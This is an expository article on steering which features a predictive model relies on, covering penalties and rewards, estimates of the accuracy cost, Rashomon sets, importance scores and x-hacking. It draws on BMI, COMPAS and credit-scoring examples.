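# Steering which features a model relies on: methods, justification and accuracy cost

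## What it means to prefer some features over others

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and estimates something unknown, such as the patient's chance of a heart attack. Ordinary fitting methods decide how much the model uses each feature solely by how closely the predictions match past outcomes. Feature steering changes the fitting procedure so that a person's preference among the features also counts. Researchers have tried it on hospital risk scores, image classifiers and models of income and credit.

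Consider a model that estimates the risk of heart disease partly from how much body fat a patient carries. Two cheap proxies for body fat are waist circumference and body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by height squared. In *Diagnostic Performance of BMI and Waist Circumference in Detecting Excess Adiposity*, Lin, Tandar and colleagues (2026) checked both against X-ray scans of 10,747 American adults. They measured the AUC, the probability that a measurement ranks a random person with excess fat above a random person without it. The AUC was nearly the same for both, at 0.876 for BMI and 0.882 for waist circumference.

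Many doctors do not consider BMI and waist circumference equally good measures. BMI does not separate fat from muscle or show where the fat sits. The usual BMI cut-off of 30 identified 88% of Black adults with excess fat but only 38% of Asian adults with excess fat, while a common pair of waist cut-offs identified 94% and 58%. In 2025 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* stopped accepting BMI alone as grounds for diagnosing obesity. According to the review *Unpacking adiposity*, the commission asks for a direct measurement of fat, BMI together with a waist-based measure, or two waist-based measures without BMI. But clinics rarely measure waists, so BMI is more practical to use. *Predicting waist circumference from body mass index* (Bozeman, Hoaglin and colleagues, 2012) therefore presents regressions that estimate missing waist measurements from BMI. A doctor concerned about validity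 would want the model to rely on waist circumference, while a manager concerned about missing records would want it to rely on BMI.

### Why ordinary fitting leaves the choice open

Fitting is a search for the parameter values, written θ, that minimise a loss. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse: usually the average squared error for a numerical outcome, and for a yes-or-no outcome the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. A penalty is a second term, which makes some ways of using the features more expensive than others:

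total = loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ)

The steering strength λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. At λ = 0 the preference has no effect, and at very large λ the penalty outweighs the loss so heavily that the predictions can become useless. A reward has the same form as the penalty, but with a minus sign.

*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument for why the loss alone cannot determine how to divide weight between identical features. Suppose waist and BMI, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, were exact copies of each other, and the model predicts θ₁ × waist + θ₂ × BMI. The prediction then equals (θ₁ + θ₂) × waist, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give every patient the same prediction. Adding the penalty λ|θ₂| discourages the use of BMI. Of all the pairs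 that sum to 1, only (1, 0) has zero penalty, so any λ above zero moves the solution there without changing accuracy.

Standard penalties have no preference among features, and they differ in whether they break this tie. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so it splits the weight evenly (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which is less than 1). The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the tie remains. Wang and colleagues warn that among highly correlated features, the lasso may keep one that is merely associated with the outcome and drop one that clinicians know affects it.

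Real features are not copies of each other, so moving weight from BMI to waist loses whatever information BMI has that waist does not. This raises the loss by an amount that an analyst can estimate before fitting. Still, different models often have nearly equal loss. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given kind whose expected loss is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's. Two analysts with the same data can choose models from this set that rely on different features. If the set contains a model that satisfies a preference, choosing it raises expected loss above the reference model's by no more than the tolerance.

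Training can consistently favour one rule even when another gives the same loss. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made small colour images that a classifier could sort perfectly by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Their neural network learned the corner rule from every random starting point they tried, and learned the top-row rule only when they added a penalty.

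### Five importance scores

An importance score is a number that a method assigns to a feature to summarise its role in a fitted model. Five such scores recur in work on steering. The examples use an invented linear model of blood pressure that adds 0.4 units for each centimetre of waist and 1.0 for each point of BMI, in a population where the standard deviation is 15 cm for waist and 6 points for BMI.

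The standardised coefficient is a linear model's coefficient multiplied by the feature's standard deviation, which removes the effect of the measuring scale. Here it is 0.4 × 15 = 6 for waist and 1.0 × 6 = 6 for BMI, although BMI's raw coefficient is 2.5 times as large as waist's.

Total split gain applies to decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question, or split, lowers the loss by some amount, and a feature's total gain is the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it. For example, if a tree's first split uses waist and lowers the loss by 40, and its two branches are then split on BMI and waist, lowering the loss by a further 10 and 5, waist's total gain is 45 and BMI's is 10.

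To compute permutation importance, we shuffle the waist measurements among the patients and run the same fitted model again. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the loss after shuffling minus the loss before. Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two. If the squared error goes from 50 to 100, the difference is 50 and the ratio is 2; a ratio of 1 means that shuffling did not change the loss. When features are correlated, shuffling creates implausible patients, such as one with a huge waist and a tiny BMI. A conditional version therefore draws the replacement from values that are plausible given the patient's other features.

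The input gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to one feature, measured at one case. In a logistic model with weight 0.8 on rescaled waist, the slope is 0.8 × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. The slope is 0.2 for a patient at 50% risk and 0.008 for a patient at 99%. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that far from the boundary between two classes, the gradient can be too small to be informative, even for a feature that moved the case far from it.

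*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP value, which is based on a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in one prediction when the feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, it equals the feature's weight times its difference from the mean. If waist has a weight of 0.4, a patient with a 110 cm waist in a population averaging 98 cm gets 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 units for waist. Analysts often average the absolute values over all patients to get one score per feature.

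That definition doesn't specify what the model should receive for a feature that is still "unknown", so the analyst must decide. One option (interventional) is to draw the value from the whole population. Another (conditional) is to draw it from people who resemble the patient on the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree in general only when the features are independent, and conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

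### Signal, reliance and score

Signal is a property of the data, and a feature has it if knowing the feature helps to predict new cases. Reliance is how much one fitted model's predictions or errors change when someone removes or alters the feature's information. A score is whatever the chosen method returns, and it may reflect signal, reliance, or neither very well.

How much signal a feature has depends on which other features are available. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor with a panel of biomarkers. She may ask whether a marker is associated with the disease at all, whether the best possible prediction needs it when all the others are available, or whether some smaller group of markers could replace it. A noisy copy of another marker has signal but no unique signal. A feature can also have unique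 signal but no signal on its own. If the outcome is "exactly one of A and B is present", and each is present half the time independently of the other, neither predicts anything alone, but together they predict the outcome perfectly. The accuracy lost by steering a model away from a feature depends on the feature's unique signal.

A feature can also have a positive score when the model does not rely on it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not BMI. The interventional SHAP values for BMI were zero, but its conditional SHAP values were not, because BMI correlates with features the model uses. Both calculations are correct, but changing the BMI in someone's record cannot change the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues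 argue that the choice of method should depend on the purpose. Conditional values suit a biologist looking for informative genes, and interventional values suit anyone asking what a particular model does, including anyone checking a steered model.

Permutation importance can also be positive for a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the outcome is unrelated to either. On intact data the model always predicts zero and its squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, so x₁ gets an importance of 2. Conversely, a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome, and not its average, carries information about the outcome but has zero permutation importance in a model that minimises squared error, because the model does not use it.

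Applied work regularly merges these ideas. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026) reports the mean absolute SHAP value as the model's "overall reliance" on each property of a cement, though it pools correlated properties into groups because they share credit. *Which Site, and When* (2026), a study of Himalayan floods and landslides, deletes the top-ranked features, refits, and takes undiminished skill as proof that the model was not really relying on them. That inference fails in the case of the two copies. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only waist, but if the analyst deletes waist and refits, BMI takes over and the loss does not change. Fisher and colleagues make the general point that comparing two fitted models does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. Refitting roughly measures the feature's unique signal, which is useful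 to know before steering because it indicates how much accuracy would be lost without the feature.

Steering can change how much a model relies on a feature, but it cannot make an uninformative feature predictive. Many steering methods act on a score meant to measure reliance, so they may lower the score without reducing the model's actual reliance on the feature.

### Forms a preference can take

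A preference such as "use less BMI" can be expressed in the fitting procedure in several forms, which differ in how much the person stating it has to specify.

- A ban removes the feature before fitting. It is simple and often leaky, because the remaining features may act as proxies from which the model can partly recover the banned one. A ban on everything outside an approved list can be very expensive. Wang and colleagues predicted a hospital-acquired infection from 4,739 variables, of which experts had endorsed 264. The endorsed ones alone gave an AUC of 0.598, against 0.760 for an ordinary lasso on all of them. For deaths in intensive care, with 16 endorsed features out of 130, the gap was smaller: 0.754 against 0.823.
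- A preferred set marks some features as favoured and leaves the rest available. Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, use two sets, one to discourage and one to encourage, and put both into a single loss.
- A weight per feature says how strongly to discourage each one. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*, scale the weight on each remaining feature by its correlation with a protected one, so that likely proxies also become more expensive. They also allow a ceiling, under which a feature costs nothing until its importance score passes a stated limit.
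- An ordering asks only for a ranking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive models with end user preference*, let users rank features on several criteria and build the ranking into a decision tree's objective.
- A mask for each example marks which inputs should be irrelevant in that case. Images need this, since a misleading patch may sit in a different corner each time. Ross and colleagues penalise the marked inputs instead of deleting them, on the grounds that human annotations may be imprecise.
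- A required shape of response constrains direction and leaves the amount free: predicted risk may never fall as waist rises, for instance.

A shape constraint would address a well-known failure that Ross and colleagues recount. A model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the records, because they had received better care from the start. The model had the direction of asthma's effect wrong, but excluding asthma altogether would have removed a real danger sign.

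### Reasons for having one

The pneumonia case is also the clearest example of a preference that aims at accuracy. A misleading feature predicts the outcome in the training data but not where people use the model, so steering the model away from it should reduce errors in use. But it will usually increase errors on test data from the same source as the training data, so the standard test can make a successful correction look harmful.

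Established knowledge is a weaker argument of the same kind. Blunk and colleagues expect that encouraging a model to use well-established features will help it generalise. Their example is the ABCD rule, a checklist for recognising melanoma that current image classifiers use only in part. The expectation is reasonable, particularly where data are scarce, but their experiments used synthetic regression data and coloured digits, so they do not show that it holds for skin lesions.

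Other reasons for preferring some features are unrelated to accuracy, and acting on them may reduce it. Zhao and colleagues name cost and privacy, since a feature that predicts well may still be expensive to collect or intrusive to ask for. Fairness is another reason. In Picchiotti and Gori's experiment on income records, a stronger penalty on race improved three fairness measures while the AUC stayed practically the same. This may not hold for a data set in which the protected feature has more predictive information that the other features lack.

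Trust doesn't fit neatly into either of the two groups. Doctors may refuse to use a model whose reasons contradict what they know, so some loss of accuracy might be worth accepting for a model they will use. Wang and colleagues, however, call a model credible only if it also predicts about as well as its rivals, which limits the preference to choices among features that predict almost equally well. The choice between waist and BMI is one example, at least for detecting excess fat. The manager who wants BMI because the clinic already records it has a different kind of reason, which would still apply if BMI predicted somewhat worse.

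## Estimating the accuracy cost before fitting

An analyst can work out most of the accuracy cost of a preference from an ordinary fit, before steering anything. A linear outcome with two features is enough to show how:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

Let x₁ be BMI and x₂ be waist circumference, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation r. The noise is unrelated to either. With plenty of data, ordinary least squares gives the weights w₁ = b₁ and w₂ = b₂. A doctor who distrusts BMI would want w₁ to be smaller than b₁.

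### Moving weight between correlated features

Lowering w₁ removes part of BMI's contribution, and the model can make up for some of the loss by raising the weight on waist. For any pair of weights, the mean squared error is the variance of the noise plus

(b₁ − w₁)² + (b₂ − w₂)² + 2r(b₁ − w₁)(b₂ − w₂)

With w₁ held fixed, the best w₂ is the one at which the derivative of this expression with respect to w₂ is zero:

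w₂ = b₂ + r(b₁ − w₁)

So if BMI gives up one unit of weight, waist takes over r units. Putting this w₂ back into the expression leaves

added error = (1 − r²)(b₁ − w₁)²

The factor 1 − r² is the share of BMI's variance that a linear prediction from waist misses. A ban sets w₁ to zero and therefore adds b₁²(1 − r²). A squared penalty, λw₁², stops short of zero. Minimising (1 − r²)(b₁ − w₁)² + λw₁² gives

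w₁ = b₁(1 − r²) / (1 − r² + λ)

The table works this out for b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5.

| Correlation r | Added error if w₁ is halved | Added error if BMI is banned | w₂ after halving | w₂ after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

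Suppose the noise has variance 1. At r = 0.95, the ordinary model explains 68.8% of the variance in the outcome, the model with half the BMI weight explains 68.0%, and the model without BMI explains 65.7%. At r = 0, the three models explain 55.6%, 44.4% and 11.1%, respectively.

In every row the ban adds four times as much error as the halving, because the added error grows with the square of the distance from the best fit. Cutting w₁ by a tenth adds only 1% of the error that a ban adds. More generally, the slope of a smooth loss is zero at its minimum, so a small first step in any direction barely raises the loss, and each further step raises it more than the one before. A doctor who would accept less reliance on BMI, rather than none, can often get most of what she wants with a small part of the added error.

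The same steering strength λ has different effects on different data sets. A λ of 0.0975 halves the weight on BMI when r = 0.95, but lowers it by only 9% when r = 0, because the same reduction in weight then increases the training error much more.

With more than two features, the only change to the formula is that r² becomes the R² from regressing BMI on all the other features. An analyst needs only BMI's standardised coefficient from the ordinary fit and this one extra regression. If the coefficient is 0.3 and the other features explain 80% of BMI's variance, banning BMI adds 0.3² × (1 − 0.8) = 0.018 to the squared error.

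In small samples, banning a feature can increase error by less than this estimate, or even reduce it. Estimating one more weight from n cases adds roughly the noise variance divided by n to the error on new cases. With 40 patients and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.025. Banning BMI adds only 0.020 at r = 0.99, so a model without it would predict slightly better.

Two upper limits on the training loss added by steering hold for nonlinear models as well as linear ones, provided that the penalty is never negative and is zero when the model ignores the feature. The steered model minimises the loss plus λ times the penalty. Its loss cannot exceed that of the best model without the feature, because that model has zero penalty and would then have a lower total. Penalising a feature therefore never adds more loss than removing it. By the same reasoning, the added loss is at most λ times the penalty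 on the ordinary fit, which the analyst can compute before steering. Both limits assume that the fitting procedure finds the true minimum, which is a safe assumption for linear models but not for neural networks.

### Why rewards are riskier than penalties

The clinic manager, who prefers BMI, might reward it instead. With a squared reward the fitting procedure minimises (1 − r²)(b₁ − w₁)² − λw₁², and the solution is the earlier one with the sign of λ reversed:

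w₁ = b₁(1 − r²) / (1 − r² − λ)

With r = 0.95 again and a reward of only 0.05, the weight on BMI rises from 1 to about 2.05, and the weight on waist falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The model now lowers its prediction for a larger waist, although the true effect of waist is positive, because the negative weight offsets the excess weight on BMI. The added error is about 0.11, which is more than banning BMI altogether would add and almost ten times what a penalty of the same size would add (0.011).

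Raising the reward to 0.09 gives a BMI weight of 13, a waist weight of about −10.9 and an added error of 14. At λ = 1 − r², here 0.0975, the squared terms cancel and the objective becomes a straight line that keeps falling as w₁ grows. Above that value, the objective curves downward. In both cases there is no minimum, and the weights the software returns depend on where it stopped. Neural networks trained with unbounded rewards have failed in a similar way. The safe range of rewards is also smallest for features that are close substitutes, where preferring one over another seems to add little error. With uncorrelated features, a reward of 0.05 would raise w₁ only to 1.05.

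A reward on the absolute value, λ|w₁|, always has a minimum, since the squared error eventually grows faster than the reward. Its solution for a positive b₁ is

w₁ = b₁ + λ / (2(1 − r²))

The reward thus adds a fixed amount to the weight, regardless of how useful the feature is. If b₁ is zero, so that BMI tells the model nothing beyond waist, a reward of 0.05 at r = 0.95 still gives BMI a weight of either +0.26 or −0.26. Both solutions are equally good, so chance variation in the sample determines whether a high BMI appears to raise or lower the outcome. The added error is only 0.006, but anyone reading the model would see an effect that does not exist. A squared reward below the critical value avoids this problem because it multiplies the weight a feature already has, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

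The manager can get what he wants more safely by penalising waist. Even removing waist completely adds only b₂²(1 − r²) = 0.024 to the mean squared error, and it raises the weight on BMI to 1.475. No value of λ can increase the error by more than 0.024.

### The cost of a ban under log loss

Under cross-entropy, also called log loss, the increase in loss from banning features has an exact lower limit that does not depend on any linear formula. The limit is calculated from entropy, written H(Y | Z), the average uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains once the features Z are known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome fully determined by the features has an entropy of zero.

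*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) gives a short proof that the lowest achievable cross-entropy equals this entropy. The cross-entropy of any model is H(Y | Z) plus a term that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. That term is never negative, and an ideal model brings it to zero. With both features, then, the lowest possible loss is H(Y | x₁, x₂), and without x₁ it is H(Y | x₂). The difference is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and x₁, given x₂:

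I(Y; x₁ | x₂) = H(Y | x₂) − H(Y | x₁, x₂)

This is the unique signal of x₁, now measured in units of loss. Any model without x₁ has a loss at least this much higher than the best possible loss with x₁.

If x₁ is a copy of x₂, knowing x₁ as well as x₂ removes no further uncertainty. The two entropies are therefore equal, and banning x₁ does not increase the loss, however well x₁ predicts on its own. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of A and B is present. Knowing only B, the best prediction is 50% for everybody, which gives a loss of one bit. Knowing both, the loss is zero, so banning A increases the loss by one bit. An analyst who screened features one at a time would expect no increase, because A alone predicts nothing.

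These two cases also show that the loss from banning several features can differ from the sum of the losses from banning each one alone. When two features are copies, banning either one loses nothing, but banning both loses all the information they carry. With exclusive-or, banning A loses one bit, and banning B as well loses nothing more. An analyst who wants to discourage several features therefore has to estimate the loss for the whole group.

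*MinShap* (2026) includes a proof that dropping a group of features leaves the best achievable score unchanged if and only if the outcome is independent of those features given the remaining ones. This is correct for log loss. The proof also lists squared error as an example, but the result doesn't quite hold there for numerical outcomes, because dropping a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome leaves the best achievable squared error unchanged.

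In the linear example, if the features and the noise are normally distributed and the noise has variance 1, the conditional mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + b₁²(1 − r²)). With b₁ = 1, banning BMI loses half a bit of information at r = 0 and 0.07 bits at r = 0.95.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so an analyst fits one flexible model with the feature and one without it and compares their log loss on held-out data. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the two models. For example, a logistic regression cannot represent exclusive-or, so its log loss would not rise when A is removed. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) describes another method, designed for choosing which measurement to take next. A second network learns to predict how much the first network's loss will fall when it is given one more feature. If both networks are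 ideal, the second network's output equals the conditional mutual information for that particular case. This could be useful for steering too, because banning a feature may reduce accuracy only slightly on average but much more for a few patients.

### How far reliance can move within a tolerance

The formulas so far estimate how much accuracy a given preference sacrifices. Fisher and colleagues instead fix the loss of accuracy they will tolerate and ask how far reliance on a feature can vary within it. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest permutation importance, expressed as a ratio, among all models in the Rashomon set. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model needs the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is large, every good model relies on the feature, and steering away from it must reduce accuracy by more than the tolerance.

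In the two-feature model this range is easy to see. A tolerance of ε allows any weight on BMI for which

|b₁ − w₁| ≤ √(ε / (1 − r²))

If the noise variance is 1 and the tolerance is 5% of that, the weight on BMI can range from 0.78 to 1.22 at r = 0 and from 0.28 to 1.72 at r = 0.95. Shuffling BMI triples the error in the ordinary fit. At r = 0.95, it multiplies the error by only 1.19 in some models within the tolerance and by about 6.4 in others. At the same r, a model that ignores BMI also qualifies if the tolerance is 10%.

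Noise also widens the range. If the tolerance is a percentage of the error, doubling the standard deviation of the noise doubles how far w₁ can move. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) also cite noisy outcomes as one cause of large Rashomon sets, and note that outcomes in bail, healthcare and lending data are noisy.

Finding the two ends of the range is itself a form of steering. Fisher and colleagues repeatedly minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss after shuffling the feature. To find the low end, they penalise models that do badly after the shuffle, which is usually no harder than ordinary fitting on an enlarged data set. To find the high end, they have to reward models for doing badly after the shuffle, and the problem can become intractable, for much the same reason that the squared reward lost its minimum. Both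 ends are easy to compute for linear models, but the paper leaves the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" mainly applies its method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The tool's formula is secret, so the paper fits flexible models to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a tolerance of about 10%. Among models within that tolerance, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 (no reliance) to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, taken together, ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Some model in the class can therefore reproduce the scores within the tolerance while ignoring race and sex, but none can while ignoring the other three variables. Refitting without race and sex slightly lowered the loss on held-out cases,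 to 0.94 times the original.

The result has limits as a justification for steering. It concerns how COMPAS scores people, not who reoffends. Fisher and colleagues also warn that prior convictions may act as a proxy for race, since arrest rates differ between groups, so a model that doesn't rely on the race column may still depend on race indirectly. The model with the most extreme reliance in a sample may also look extreme partly because of overfitting or an error in measuring its reliance. For race and sex, resampling the data widened the range of reliance from 1.00–1.56 to 1.00–1.73.

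Ordinary permutation importance is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy lost by banning a feature. In the linear example at r = 0.95, shuffling BMI in the ordinary fit adds 2 to the squared error, while refitting without BMI adds 0.098, about a twentieth as much. Refitting adds less error because the new model can use waist in place of BMI.

The conditional version of the score comes much closer to the cost of a ban. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting BMI from the other features and swapping only the residuals, the parts the prediction misses, between patients. This assumes that the residuals have the same distribution at every waist size. In the linear example, the swap adds 2b₁²(1 − r²) = 0.195 to the mean squared error, twice the cost of the ban, because it removes each patient's real residual and also adds another patient's. Halving the conditional score of a well-fitted linear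 model therefore gives a quick estimate of what a ban would cost.

### Good models disagree about which features matter

Real data sets often allow this much freedom in which features a model relies on. Rudin and colleagues fitted several kinds of model to credit records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to predict who would default on a loan. The table gives the test accuracy of four of them and the factor by which the loss grew when they shuffled each of three features: an external risk score, the number of credit inquiries in the last six months, and the balance owed on revolving credit as a share of the limit.

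| Model | Test accuracy | External risk score | Recent inquiries | Revolving balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is less than they vary between test folds. Yet the revolving balance is the most important of the three features in the logistic regression and irrelevant in the additive model. An outside risk score presumably draws on much of the same credit history as the other columns, which would explain why a model can do without any one of them.

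Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, made the comparison systematic. A Rashomon set normally contains one kind of model, whereas a CASHomon set contains every model within the tolerance from several kinds, here decision trees, boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and penalised linear models. The name comes from CASH (combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation), the task of choosing the kind of model and its settings together. Ewald and colleagues drew 8,000 settings for each kind of model on nine data sets and kept the models whose error was within 5% of the best.

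On a version of the COMPAS data in which every feature is a yes-or-no question, every kind of model was accurate enough to be included. Ewald and colleagues rescaled the permutation scores so that each model's top feature scored 1. Among near-optimal sparse trees, the scores for two questions about prior offences ranged from 0 to 1. One of these questions scored near 0 or near 1 in most trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed set. Part of this spread is unsurprising, because both questions come from the same count of prior offences and a model can use one in place of the other. Still, an analyst who had looked only at trees would have judged that feature's importance differently.

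The kind of model also affects what counts as near-optimal. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, no sparse tree of the type that Ewald and colleagues compared came within 5% of the best model overall. An analyst who steers a tree and compares it only with the best tree may find a negligible loss of accuracy and miss a much larger loss from choosing a tree.

Looking at one model is even less reliable. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature importance ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on one called anneal and −0.22 on one called bank. Using 100 trees instead of one raised tau to 0.59 on anneal and 0.64 on bank.

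Instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If two good models put the features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change when the model does. A survey of 77 public data sets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The proposed remedy is to average over many models and report a tie between interchangeable features. Steering instead breaks the tie by deliberately favouring one feature. The ranking may then stay the same across training runs, but that stability comes from the preference and is not evidence that the favoured feature predicts better.

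### Freedom to choose, and freedom to choose conveniently

Rudin and colleagues see this mostly as good news. If hundreds of good models exist, some probably satisfy a preference that the user would struggle to express as a penalty. An analyst can list them all and pick the one that relies least on BMI, or one in which predicted risk never falls as waist size rises. She can also change her mind without refitting, which helps people who recognise a flaw only when they see it.

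Computation used to be the obstacle to listing every near-optimal model. Algorithms that do this exist only for simple model types, such as sparse trees and additive models, and they can need a lot of memory and time. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes an approximation for sparse trees that cuts running time and memory by orders of magnitude and regularly recovers almost all of the near-optimal models.

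For linear models, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes how to save the 1,000 best models that use at most a given number of features and count how often each feature appears. In a synthetic test with 1,000 correlated features and ten allowed per model, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, with a similar importance score. These counts are a quick guide to how much accuracy a model would lose by avoiding a feature. The loss will be large if nearly every good model uses the feature, and small if a neighbour often replaces it.

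Several interactive tools help people look through such sets. TimberTrek arranges sparse decision trees in a ring-shaped chart, where users can follow the branches to trees that start with an acceptable feature. Rudin and colleagues show it with 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data. GAM Changer works on generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. A doctor who sees the predicted risk dip where it should rise can redraw that part of the curve. Because the user edits a model instead of choosing one from the set, the edited model may fall outside the tolerance, and someone has to measure its loss again.

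Iin (2025), in *VAR*, presents a tool for comparing models that perform almost equally well by plotting their results on a second criterion, such as accuracy on cases with missing values. This criterion matters to the clinic manager because two models may be equally accurate on complete records, but the one that requires a waist measurement is of little use for patients whose waist nobody measured.

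The same freedom lets someone pick a model after the fact for its explanation rather than its predictions, which *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) calls x-hacking. The paper examines AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that build and compare models automatically, on 28 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Its XHack score is 1 minus the largest share of near-optimal models that place the same feature among their top few. A score of 0 means that all of these models have at least one top feature in common, while 0.6 means that no feature is among the top few in more than 40% of them.

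For AutoGluon, the typical score was close to zero at small tolerances. For H2O, it was much higher and varied more between data sets, and the gap remained as the tolerance grew. Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O users are much more exposed to x-hacking. H2O users may well be more exposed, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers capped H2O at 20 models because of memory errors, and they took the importance scores for its neural networks from the networks' weights, while all of AutoGluon's importance scores came from shuffling. Some of the disagreement among H2O's models may therefore come from measuring importance in two different ways.

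A score of zero is also less reassuring than Woźnica and colleagues suggest. They write that it rules out manipulating the story without losing accuracy, but it requires the models to agree on only one feature. Every model might rank income near the top while only half rely on postcode, and a lender could still pick whichever half he preferred. For someone with a preference about postcode, a more useful quantity is the share of near-optimal models that rank it highly, which Woźnica and colleagues compute as a step towards their score.

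Choosing a model within a tolerance also changes predictions for individual people, even when average accuracy hardly changes. In the linear example, halving the weight on BMI at r = 0.95 adds only 0.024 to the squared error, but the typical prediction moves by 0.16, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For a patient whose BMI is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose waist is 1 above, the prediction falls by 0.28. If the clinic treats everyone above a cut-off, some patients will move across it. Woźnica and colleagues measure this effect as ambiguity, the share of cases that at least one near-optimal model classifies differently from the best model. Ambiguity was also higher for H2O.

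An honest preference differs from x-hacking mostly in when the analyst states it and what she discloses. A doctor hides nothing if she says before fitting that she wants the model to rely less on BMI, explains why, and then reports how much accuracy the model lost. Suppose instead that a lender tries many models, keeps the additive one from the FICO comparison, and announces that revolving debt plays no part in his decisions. This is true of his model, but his customers would be wrong to conclude that revolving debt does not predict default, since an almost equally accurate logistic regression relies on it more than on either of the other two features. If he published the range of reliance on revolving debt across the good models, next to the figure for his chosen model, customers could see that he had a choice.

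## Steering linear models with feature-specific penalties

Linear models are the easiest to steer, because each feature has a single weight and a penalty can act on it directly. The simplest method gives every feature its own penalty factor. glmnet, a widely used R package for penalised regression, minimises one of these totals:

weighted lasso: ½ × mean squared error + λ × Σ vⱼ|wⱼ|

weighted ridge: ½ × mean squared error + λ × Σ ½vⱼwⱼ²

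Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j and vⱼ is its penalty factor, which is 1 unless the analyst changes it. Someone who distrusts BMI could set its factor to 3 and leave waist circumference at 1. A factor of zero removes the penalty. The package's guide suggests this for features such as age and sex, which medical researchers may always want to include. An unpenalised feature stays in the model even if it predicts nothing, so this option suits short lists of features.

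glmnet rescales the factors so that they add up to the number of features. With two features, factors of 1 and 3 become 0.5 and 1.5, so raising BMI's factor also lowers the penalty on waist. An analyst who changes the factors should therefore choose λ again.

### How lasso and ridge divide the weight

Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a weight of 0.5 in the ordinary fit, and λ is 0.2. The preferred feature has a penalty factor v of 1 and the other has a v of 3. The lasso subtracts λv from the size of each weight and stops at zero, which leaves weights of 0.3 for the preferred feature and 0 for the other. Ridge divides each weight by 1 + λv, which leaves 0.42 and 0.31. Ridge never sets a weight to exactly zero, however large the factor.

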